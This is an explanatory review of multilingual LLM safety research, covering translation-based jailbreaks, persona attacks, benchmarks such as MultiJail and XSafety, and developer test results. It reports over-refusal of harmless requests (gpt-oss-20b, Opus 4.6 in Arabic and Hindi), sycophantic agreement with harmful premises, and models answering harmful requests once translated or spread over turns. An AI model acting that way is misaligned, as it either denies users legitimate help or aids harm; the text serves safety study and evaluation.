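# Why AI safety training fails across languages: training gaps, adversarial prompts and filters

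## How safety training and filters work, and which languages they cover

Safety training teaches large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Developers have done this training mostly in English, and a model that refuses a request in English will sometimes answer the same request in another language. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from a public test set, then sent them to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to just under 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu.

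GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer commercial models mostly withstood single translated requests in a 2026 replication by Marx and Dunaiski, cited in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026). When the requester spread the attempt over several turns of conversation, though, the models still gave harmful answers at rates of roughly 42% to 71%, depending on the model and the language.

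Failures like these have two possible explanations. One is a structural gap, in which the model learned to refuse in the languages of its safety data but that behaviour did not carry over to Zulu, so safeguards are weaker for ordinary Zulu requests, whoever sends them. The other is a prompt-level attack, or jailbreak, in which someone deliberately words a request to make the model answer what it would otherwise refuse. The two call for different remedies. A structural gap exposes even Zulu speakers who are not trying to get around the safeguards, and the obvious repair is training in Zulu or a filter that reads Zulu. Adding languages to the training data would not by itself stop jailbreaks, because an attacker can write one in any language, including English.

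### From pretraining to refusal

A model learns languages during pretraining, before any safety training. It learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, much of it from the web, where English is far more common than most other languages. This objective doesn't distinguish safe answers from dangerous ones. If the collection includes some Zulu, the model picks up some Zulu, and it also picks up whatever harmful knowledge the collection contains in any language.

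Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to make those answers more probable. For safety, they include harmful requests paired with refusals. They also have to include harmless requests paired with proper answers, because a model trained on too many refusals starts refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

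A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer. For preference data, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. When the prompt is harmful, the rater usually picks a refusal over an answer that complies.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these comparisons to use in two steps. First a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

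P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model then answers a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It trains on the pairs themselves and minimises, over all of them,

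−log σ( β [ log( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β controls how closely the new model keeps to the old one. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the starting point, than the rejected one does.

The prompts x determine which languages this training covers. If none of them is in Zulu, then no rater has compared two Zulu answers, the reward model has not scored any in training, and the DPO loss contains no Zulu term. Refusal in Zulu then depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language appears in another without training in the second. The formulas don't determine how much transfer occurs, but we should expect some, because the same weights process every language and a change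 that produces refusals in English also alters what the model does with Zulu.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of the problem and finds causes at more than one of these stages. Pretraining covers languages unevenly, preference data from native speakers is scarce, and the internal representations that support refusal transfer poorly. The review also reports that too few evaluations take local culture into account, so some failures go unnoticed.

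### Where a guard model sits

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Unlike the methods described so far, it does not change the main model's weights. A developer can put it before the main model, where it reads the incoming request and can block it, or after the main model, where it reads the drafted answer, often together with the request, and can withhold it. This blocking at the time of use is called reactive filtering. Developers commonly combine it with training. According to Yong and colleagues, companies first apply RLHF with safety data, then have annotators try to break the model (red-teaming), and patch the problems they find with filters or more RLHF.

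A guard model is also trained on data, and the languages it covers may differ from those the main model's safety training covers. For example, a guard model that handles Zulu poorly may miss a harmful Zulu request that the main model then refuses, or a guard model that handles Zulu well may block a request that the main model would have answered.

An outside tester of a commercial service usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the request filter, the model's training or the answer filter. If a new version of the service gives fewer unsafe answers in Zulu, its developer may have extended safety training to Zulu, or may have only added a better filter. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, and running the main model without a filter.

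A missing refusal is weak evidence that a model gave harmful help, so *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) treats a lower refusal rate as a reason to look separately for unsafe answers. Yong and colleagues sorted GPT-4's replies into those that engaged with the request, refused it or were unclear. GPT-4 refused under 5% of the Hmong requests, against 17% of the Zulu ones, which makes Hmong look less protected if only refusals are counted. But it engaged with only 29% of the Hmong requests. Most of the other replies were unclear, and often GPT-4 just named the language or translated the request into English.

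### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much training text is available. A common measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sorted 23 languages this way.

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages tested by Aziz and colleagues |
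|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

They use each language's share of Common Crawl as a proxy because developers usually do not release their models' pretraining mixtures. The proxy can be very inaccurate for a single model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applies the same cut-offs to Qwen3-32B and finds that Chinese does not follow the pattern of the other languages it tests. The paper points out that a Chinese laboratory built Qwen3, so the model was probably trained on much more Chinese than Common Crawl's share would suggest.

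Researchers also differ on which tier some languages belong in. Onuoha and colleagues trace the 0.1% threshold to a 2023 paper by Lai and co-authors, from which later safety benchmarks adopted it. Swahili is low-resource by that threshold, but Onuoha and colleagues place it in the middle tier because developers can find more safety data for it than for Hausa. In 2023, Yong and colleagues used a different measure of available data and classified Arabic and Hindi as high-resource, one tier above where Aziz and colleagues put them. These choices can affect a study's results. Hindi had the highest unsafe-response rate in Yong and colleagues' high-resource tier, so moving it to a lower tier would make the high-resource tier look safer.

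A language's share of Common Crawl roughly measures its pretraining text, not its safety training data. A language with little web text will tend to have little safety data as well, so when failures rise as the web share falls, either shortage could be responsible. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* presents these as separate hypotheses. Limited pretraining could leave a model unable to recognise a harmful request, while limited safety training could leave it able to recognise the request but not disposed to refuse. Distinguishing between them requires training information broken down by language, and controlled comparisons that vary one kind of coverage while holding the other fixed.

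### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), described two ways safety training fails. In mismatched generalisation, the model learned in pretraining to handle a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. In competing objectives, a request is worded so that the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe, and the model complies.

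Failures on translated requests seem to be cases of mismatched generalisation, which is how Yong and colleagues explained GPT-4's failures. A plain request in Zulu puts no pressure on the model. It can get an unsafe answer simply because the model understands Zulu and its safety training did not cover the language. On this account, unsafe answers need not keep increasing as languages get rarer, because the model must still understand the request. GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers to requests in Hmong and Guarani than in Zulu, and far more unclear ones, as one would expect if it understood those languages less well. However, Yong and colleagues did not establish this, and poor machine translation of the requests could have had the same effect.

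Adversarial wording seems to work through competing objectives. In a persona attack, for instance, the request tells the model to play a character without scruples, and much of the model's other training rewards following such instructions. For comparison, Yong and colleagues tested a widely shared attack of this kind in English, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers 56% of the time, about the same rate as for Zulu requests without adversarial wording. Because failures with different causes can occur at nearly the same rate, the mechanism can't be inferred from the rate alone.

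Training gaps and adversarial prompts overlap, because an attacker can deliberately choose a language that safety training covers poorly. The most often quoted figure from the 2023 paper, 79%, is the success rate for a hypothetical attacker who tries each request in four low-resource languages and needs only one of them to work. A single attempt in Zulu succeeded 53% of the time. Disguises such as encoded text are also deliberate, but they work much as translation does, by putting the request into a form that the model can decode but that safety training left out.

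Adversarial wordings, like unfamiliar languages, can succeed because the safety training data doesn't cover them. Two of the other known attacks in the same comparison succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may already have added defences against them. If training on examples of a wording is enough to defeat it, then its earlier success came partly from the lack of such examples. An attacker can also translate an adversarial wording, so the wording and the language may both help a single request succeed.

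"Structural gap" and "prompt-level attack" describe whether a failure occurs across ordinary requests in a language or only under special wording. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's terms, "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalisation", describe why the model fails. Structural gaps usually involve mismatched generalisation, and prompt-level attacks usually involve competing objectives, but encoded text is a prompt-level attack that works by mismatched generalisation.

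### Which languages safety training covers

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and found a growing gap in research attention between English and other languages. Even high-resource languages other than English received minimal attention, and few papers studied a non-English language on its own. Papers on English often didn't state which language they had studied, so readers can easily mistake a finding about English for one about models in general. The review covers only published research, and a company's safety training data could include a broader range of languages.

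The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and where it does, it is limited to a handful of high-resource ones. This summary of the field does not establish what training any particular model received. Yoo and colleagues, for example, suspect that Qwen3 received different amounts or types of conversational training in different languages, but they cannot test this without access to the data.

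*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) presents an open training corpus of more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages. Its account of how the corpus was built helps explain why such corpora are scarce. Native speakers willing to write harmful prompts are costly and slow to recruit. Machine translation carries English concerns into the new language and misses local ones. A well-aligned model is also likely to refuse to translate harmful prompts.

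Their pipeline produced the million prompts from 2,500 English ones by translating them, rephrasing them and, in some cases, adding local references. Safety experts fluent in the languages checked a sample and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. When they disagreed with a "benign" label, it was often because the prompt still read as harmful. This is a weakness in the training data, since the benign prompts are meant to keep models from refusing harmless requests.

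Guard models are advertised as covering more languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) lists the reported figures as 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, and notes that their multilingual data relies substantially on machine translation of English safety data.

Counting the languages that safety datasets cover can hide differences in the quality and content of each language's data. Onuoha and colleagues audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 safety datasets separately. Some material that its creators described as native-written was machine-translated from English. Reports of how well annotators agreed were missing most often for the language with the fewest resources. In one project that put Hausa and Swahili through identical steps, part of the Hausa material fell below the project's own threshold for acceptable translation, while the Swahili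 passed comfortably. Swahili does better than Hausa on most other measures too, but the auditors found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either language.

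## Benchmarks that ask the same harmful requests in many languages

Gaps in the safety data would do little harm if refusal transferred well from English to other languages. Researchers usually test this transfer with a parallel benchmark. They translate one set of harmful requests into several languages, send every version to the same model and label each answer safe or unsafe. If the translations are good, the requests are equally harmful in every language, so differences in the requests can't explain a higher unsafe-response rate in Bengali than in English.

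Few research teams can read answers in thirty languages, so teams usually translate the answers back into English and have a person or another language model label the English text. Answers labelled "unclear" or "invalid" still count towards the total number of answers, so a model that barely understands a language can have a low unsafe-response rate in it.

### Early results

Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in twelve languages besides English, four in each of three resource tiers. Their 79% attack success rate for low-resource languages counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four languages. The rates for individual languages were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani, an average of 35%.

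Combining languages raises the figure because a request that fails in one language can still succeed in another. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.53)(1 − 0.43)(1 − 0.29)(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.84

The measured rate is a little lower, so the successes overlapped somewhat more than they would by chance. Adding a language can never lower a combined rate. The combined rate is a fair estimate of the risk from an attacker who can try several languages, but for someone who writes only in Guarani the relevant figure is 16%. The difference between tiers holds whether the rates are averaged or combined. The four high-resource languages averaged 3.4% and reached 11% combined.

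Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called MultiJail in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It has 315 English requests, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's collection of red-teaming conversations. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate, but native speakers translated the MultiJail requests into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and a second group of native speakers checked a sample.

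ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the requests in English, 4.3% in the high-resource languages and 14.9% in the low-resource ones. The rates for GPT-4 were just under 1%, 3.6% and 10.2%. When an attacker could try all nine languages, the rates rose to 45% for ChatGPT and 27% for GPT-4.

In a pilot using only the 15 requests from OpenAI's report, machine-translated into 30 languages, ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. Those requests were designed to get past safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference in rates between the two tests. Both tests showed the same trend across tiers, but the rate itself depends heavily on which requests a benchmark includes.

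A third benchmark from 2023, XSafety, was built mostly from Chinese material. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) removed items tied to Chinese places or customs and kept 200 for each of 14 safety issues. They translated these with Google Translate and paid professional translators to correct the output in two rounds. The translators could also change sentences that would not seem harmful in their own culture. The benchmark has 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages.

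| Model | Unsafe in English | Average of other languages | Lowest other language | Highest other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | Chinese, 8.1% | Bengali, 37.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | Russian, 14.1% | Japanese, 29.9% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 14.6% | 23.6% | French, 16.8% | Hindi, 36.5% |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | French, 9.4% | Bengali, 81.6% |

All four models did worse outside English, but the worst language differed between models. Google's PaLM-2 did worst in Japanese, which makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses less often in Arabic (9.2%) than in German (14.7%), although German has far more web text. Resource tiers describe averages over several languages, so they are a poor guide to a model's safety in any single one.

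XSafety's averages also combine two kinds of failure. Six of its 14 issues are what Wang and colleagues call instruction attacks, such as telling the model to play a role, and the rest are mostly ordinary requests and remarks. A high XSafety score in Hindi could therefore reflect a structural gap, weak resistance to adversarial wording, or both.

### Two ways to count a failure

A model that answers a request unsafely in another language might have done so in English too. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 harmful requests safely in English and 10 unsafely. When researchers translate all 100 into language L, the model gives unsafe answers to 27 of the 90 it answered safely in English and to 6 of the other 10.

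The bypass rate looks only at the requests that the model answered safely in English: 27 of 90, or 30%. The overall unsafe-response rate in L uses all the requests: 33 of 100, or 33%. They are related as follows:

unsafe rate in L = P(safe in English) × bypass rate + P(unsafe in English) × P(unsafe in L, given unsafe in English)

= 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.33

The 30% measures how often translation defeats an English refusal, while the 33% measures how often the model is unsafe for people who write in L, who are exposed to every unsafe answer, including those that English speakers would also get. The difference between the languages, 33 − 10 = 23 percentage points, is the net result of 27 answers becoming unsafe and 4 becoming safe, so a small difference can hide many changes in both directions.

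The bypass rate counts only changes from safe to unsafe answers, so noise can inflate it. If a model's answers vary between runs, some of the 90 requests it answered safely in English would get an unsafe answer on a second try in English too. Deng and colleagues reduce this problem by setting the randomness of the model's output to zero. But a model may also respond differently to an English paraphrase of the same request, and without a paraphrase baseline it is hard to know how much of a 30% bypass rate is due to the change of language.

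*Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four models in 74 languages, using only questions that all four had refused in English. Every unsafe answer in another language therefore counts as a bypass, and all the models get the same questions. The drawback is that the set excludes any question that even one model answered in English.

### Ten models in 79 languages

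*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), the broadest recent study of this kind, tests ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It reports mean bypass rates, which measure how often a model answers unsafely in another language when its English answer was safe, of 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

The risk was concentrated in some language families, and the ranking of families by risk was broadly similar across models. This similarity is hard to interpret because the ranking is confounded with what Migone calls translation degeneracy, roughly how badly translation breaks down in a language. Ten models could all do badly in the same family because they all received the same broken text. The rankings also differed between models, and those differences remained significant under every control Migone applied. Bad translation alone is a less likely explanation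 for the differences, since all the models presumably received the same translations.

Migone also found that bypass rates do not rank the models reliably. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three conditioning schemes meant to estimate the same quantity, although no answer had changed. To extend the example above, suppose a second model answers all 100 requests safely in English and 33 of them unsafely in L. Its bypass rate is 33%, compared with 30% for the first model, so it looks worse even though it is safer in English and equally safe in L. Counting only the 90 requests that both models answered safely in English can reverse the order. If 7 of the second model's 33 failures are among the ten excluded requests, it has 26 failures in 90, or 29%, while the first model stays at 30%.

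These numbers are invented, and conditioning schemes can differ in other ways too. Still, a buyer who chose a model by its bypass-rate ranking might be relying on a difference produced by the counting method. The finding that all ten models had substantial bypass rates is more reliable than any ranking of them.

The ten models are probably not the newest, because Migone's study may be the same as one whose results Welo Data (2025), a company that supplies multilingual training data, announced in November 2025. That study covered the same number of models and languages, with 210,000 model-prompt pairs. A paper on Welo Data's website, *Global Security Blind Spots*, has nearly the same title as Migone's, and Web Summit (2026), a technology conference, hosts the announcement in a file under Migone's name. If the two studies are the same, the models' answers date from 2025 or earlier, and the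 company behind the study has a commercial interest in showing that models need more multilingual data.

Rates above 20% also seem to conflict with the 2026 replication described earlier, in which newer commercial models mostly withstood single translated requests. Differences in the models, requests or labelling could explain this.

### Smaller gaps, and better-resourced languages

A much smaller test gives a lower figure for one open-weight model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, on 75 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The 75 exclude copyright requests, which turned out to measure capability more than safety. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave between 5 and 8 in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, a total of 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%).

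The 9.3% is not directly comparable with the 79% for GPT-4, because the 79% came from trying four languages per request and the 9.3% from trying one. The note compares them and describes the decline as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. In Bengali, which both studies tested, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13% of the requests in 2023, against 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models and requests differ, so even this comparison is loose, but it shows little of the improvement suggested by the drop from 79% to 9.3%.

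The Llama test's small samples limit what it can establish about particular languages. Llama gave no unsafe answers in 75 English attempts, but its true rate in English could still be as high as about 4%. The highest rate for any group of requests was 24%, for Yoruba requests that came with a passage of context. That figure comes from six answers that a machine labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

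Newer open-weight models differ widely in how safely they respond across languages. In October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues reported that Olmo-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave unsafe answers 1.1% of the time in Chinese, 26.8% in Belarusian and 2.8% in Amharic. Alibaba's Qwen-27B gave none in any of the three. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was also close to zero, but it refused harmless counterparts of the requests at a high rate in every language. It would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark with only harmful requests. Benchmarks therefore also need harmless requests in the same language to distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses too much.

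Most of the studies so far concentrate on languages with little text, but models' safety also differs among languages that developers serve comparatively well. M-ALERT, a benchmark from 2024, has 75,000 prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, according to the paper-summary site deep-diver. It was used to test ten models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. *AI's Language Gap*, an account of the work by the software vendor PromptLayer, describes cases in which a model answered a prompt safely in one of these languages and unsafely in another. Each of the five languages makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, so a shortage of web text is an unlikely explanation. English is not always the safer language in these cases, and with this many prompts some disagreement between languages would occur by chance.

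*LinguaSafe* (2025) widens the range to 12 languages, from well-resourced ones to Malay and Bengali. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of national-security prompts adapted to different countries, puts LinguaSafe's size at 45,000 entries. *LinguaSafe* argues that models with a weak grasp of a culture can be too lenient with some of its harmful content and too strict with some of its harmless content. Translated English requests cannot measure this well, so the benchmark uses several kinds of text.

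### Translated, adapted and native requests

Lemofouet and colleagues describe LinguaSafe as a combination of translated, adapted and native requests. Translated requests keep the original meaning. Adapted requests, also called localised or trans-created, keep the type of harm but change details such as places, laws or slurs to fit the new setting. Speakers of the language write native requests from scratch.

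Translation makes languages easy to compare, since each gets the same requests, but it limits what a benchmark can test. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, point out that a benchmark translated from English mostly measures how well safety behaviour learned in high-resource settings transfers. It will not include a form of abuse that exists only in Hausa. Requests written originally in Hausa can include that abuse, but then the Hausa and English sets differ, and a higher unsafe-response rate in Hausa could mean only that its writers were better at finding the model's weak spots.

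Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of safety and 10 of general language ability. Only two consist entirely of translations from English, and two entirely of machine-generated text. Native speakers wrote all of the material in eight, and the other 25 mix methods. Mustafa and Wu still identify reliance on translated English prompts as a recurring pattern, since a mixed benchmark can be mostly translation.

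Low-resource languages are the main focus of only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks, but of 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks. This suggests that researchers can find people to write and check text in these languages, but have more often done so for purposes other than safety testing. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Bengali, which many benchmarks place in that group, has more than 200 million.

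For the review, Mustafa also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features, such as native data, local categories of harm and separate results for each language. Totals ranged from 3 to 14 out of 18. Wu rescored a sample of 12 benchmarks without seeing Mustafa's scores, and the two agreed exactly on 51% of the individual scores and were within one point on 92%. The totals can separate strong designs from weak ones, but a difference of one or two points means little.

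tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that participants in a 2026 competition submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, from which the organisers kept 4,216. A third of these are in Swahili and about 3% are in Amharic. The organisers have published no results for individual models, and comparing languages directly would be difficult anyway because the tests were written separately in each language. Many of the tests also use role-play or hypothetical scenarios, so they do not isolate how a model responds to an ordinary request.

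Neuwinger and colleagues compared English, translated and culturally localised versions of their prompts. Localised prompts produced a higher rate of unsafe answers than plain translation did for one model, but a lower rate in most languages for the others. Perhaps some local references make the harm more obvious, or make the request harder for a model to understand. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a benchmark's translated requests give a lower bound on the failures that native speakers would meet.

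### Errors from judges, cut-off answers and weak translations

Judge models make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge for XSafety and had people check 1,400 of its labels, of which 88.5% were right. They also tried GPT-4 as the judge and examined 100 cases where the two disagreed. ChatGPT was right in 76 of them, and GPT-4 had labelled 70 safe answers unsafe, so the choice of judge alone could have changed a model's score noticeably. Errors that are equally common in every language would mostly shift all the scores together, but errors that are more common in Hindi than in English could create or hide a gap between the two. For this reason, some test teams have people check the judge's labels, as in the ten-language exercise behind *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

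Judge models have also had safety training, so they may refuse to judge. While building *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety resource for African languages, the researchers tested several models as judges on 50 prompts per language. For unsafe prompts in the native language, up to 70% of the judgments failed or were blocked. Discarding these cases would remove many of the most harmful requests from the results. The researchers also classify answers separately by safety and language quality, so that a garbled answer does not count as a good refusal.

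Limiting the length of answers can also bias the comparison. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and many scripts need more tokens than English for the same content. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) limited answers to 768 tokens, which cut off more answers in other languages than in English. A cut-off answer is less specific and less useful to someone with bad intentions, so it gets a lower harmfulness score. Where direct requests still got higher harmfulness scores in other languages than in English, the true difference was probably larger than the measured one.

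Weaker ability in a language lowers harmfulness scores in the same way. When Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse long adversarial prompts, its answers averaged 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English and 51 in other languages. The researchers think this gap reflects the model's weaker ability to follow the elaborate role-play outside English, rather than greater safety. They recommend reporting results for direct and adversarial requests separately, but XSafety's overall averages do not separate them.

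Poor translation can push the scores either way. If a translation loses the harmful meaning, the model may give a harmless answer because the question is now harmless. In the GPT-4 test, a request for a hacking script could get an answer about a theatre play. A translation can also remove the cue that would have triggered a refusal but keep the dangerous content. Native translators reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found severe mistranslations even in MultiJail.

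### Agreeing with harmful opinions

All the benchmarks above use requests that a model ought to refuse. A model can also do harm by agreeing with a false or dangerous opinion, even if the user asks for nothing forbidden. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to affirm a user's view whatever its merits, and a refusal score would not detect it.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured sycophancy in six open models and 38 languages. They wrote prompts on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and two fixed replies to each prompt, one that endorses the user's premise and one that disagrees or declines. They translated the prompts and replies by machine. Two people fluent in each language reviewed the translations and agreed on 90% of their ratings.

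The models did not write anything in this test. For each reply y, made up of N tokens t₁ to t_N, the researchers computed how probable the model found it after the prompt x, averaged over its length:

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

An item counted as sycophantic if the endorsing reply had the higher S. This avoids a problem in the other benchmarks, where a model that writes poor Khmer can get a lower score by producing nonsense.

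Models were more sycophantic in the five languages nearly absent from instruction training, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in the 19 high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages. On safety-critical topics in those five languages, several models preferred the endorsing reply more than 70% of the time. Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 3 showed almost no increase in the middle group of 14 languages, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the two models' training in those languages. This fits the idea that language coverage in training matters, but it is only a correlation, based on six models that differ in many other ways.

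The increase was also about the same for every type of topic. For Qwen 2.5 7B it was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on safety-critical ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models offer no extra protection where it is most needed. Poor comprehension could also produce similar increases on topics as different as entertainment and crime. A model that understands little Khmer cannot judge the content of either reply, so its preference may depend on surface features, such as how many of the user's own words a reply repeats. Scoring the same two replies without the user's message would give some idea of how large this effect is.

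### Why a gap between languages does not identify its cause

Models are often less safe outside English on parallel benchmarks, and this pattern has appeared with different requests, translators, judges and generations of models. But Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 model configurations they examined were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

These benchmarks cannot explain why unsafe-response rates differ between languages, because translating a request changes several things at once. Pretraining text and safety data may both be scarcer in the new language, the translation may be faulty, and the judge may be less accurate on text translated back into English. Some of these changes raise the unsafe-response rate and others lower it, so two languages with the same score can have different problems. Yong and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their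 own test, which showed how translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards but not why.

In the XSafety study, Wang and colleagues added an instruction telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the original language, and its unsafe answers to non-English requests fell by 42%. ChatGPT could evidently answer many of these requests safely in the user's language, which suggests that its English safety training had not fully carried over. But an added instruction can also make a model more cautious in general, and the result covers only one 2023 model, in languages it already understood fairly well.

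## Tests of released models by developers, governments and civil society

Before releasing a model, developers test how it handles harmful requests, sometimes in several languages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its results in documents called system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's frontier model in February 2026, gives separate rates for seven languages, for both harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

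### Anthropic's results in seven languages

Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response, so the unsafe-response rate is 100% minus that share. The table shows this rate for Opus 4.6 and an older model, Sonnet 4.5, along with how often each refused a harmless request.

| Language | Opus 4.6, unsafe | Opus 4.6, over-refusal | Sonnet 4.5, unsafe | Sonnet 4.5, over-refusal |
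|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.04% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% | 1.54% | 0.09% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% | 2.66% | 0.14% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 1.81% | 0.07% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% | 2.91% | 0.08% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 2.08% | 0.13% |

Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, both gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any of the other six languages. Sonnet 4.5 followed the more familiar pattern, giving unsafe answers about twice as often in Korean as in English, but even in Korean less than 3% of its answers were unsafe.

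Opus 4.6 had a low unsafe rate in Arabic, but it refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English, and about twice as often in Korean. These are the three medium-resource languages among the seven, based on their share of Common Crawl. A model that is a little quicker to refuse in Arabic will give fewer unsafe answers there and also turn away more harmless requests, without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic reads the figures in much the same way, as a slightly different balance of caution in some languages.

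That explanation doesn't fit Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which gave more unsafe responses in Hindi than in English (1.61% against 1.00%) and also refused more harmless requests (0.26% against 0.04%). Being quicker to refuse would have raised over-refusals but lowered unsafe responses, so Haiku 4.5 seems to have been slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Hindi. The differences are small, though, and Anthropic gives no error bars by language.

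The test is also too easy to reveal much. Anthropic describes it as saturated, meaning that recent models score close to 100%. When every score is above 99%, no two languages can differ by more than a point. To spread the scores out, Anthropic had a model generate a harder set, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas. The purpose of some harmful requests was less obvious, and some harmless ones came with long justifications. Opus 4.6 still gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.04% of the harmless English prompts in the ordinary test, often because it treated a detailed explanation as a sign of bad faith. Anthropic ran the harder set only in English, so the results don't show whether a long justification in Hindi would produce more refusals or fewer.

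The only breakdown to hand for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, is second-hand, from *Section 8*, a set of online notes on the model's system card. According to these notes, the model gave harmless responses 97.84% of the time, with minimal differences between the same seven languages. The subject of the request mattered far more than its language. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category new to the test, while Opus 4.6 failed on fewer than 5% of them.

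According to the notes, Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% overall on the revised test, while its seven language scores in the February system card averaged 99.64%. If both figures are right, its unsafe rate roughly doubled because Anthropic had changed the questions, even though the model was the same. It is therefore risky to compare results between system cards when the differences are this small.

### One rate for all languages

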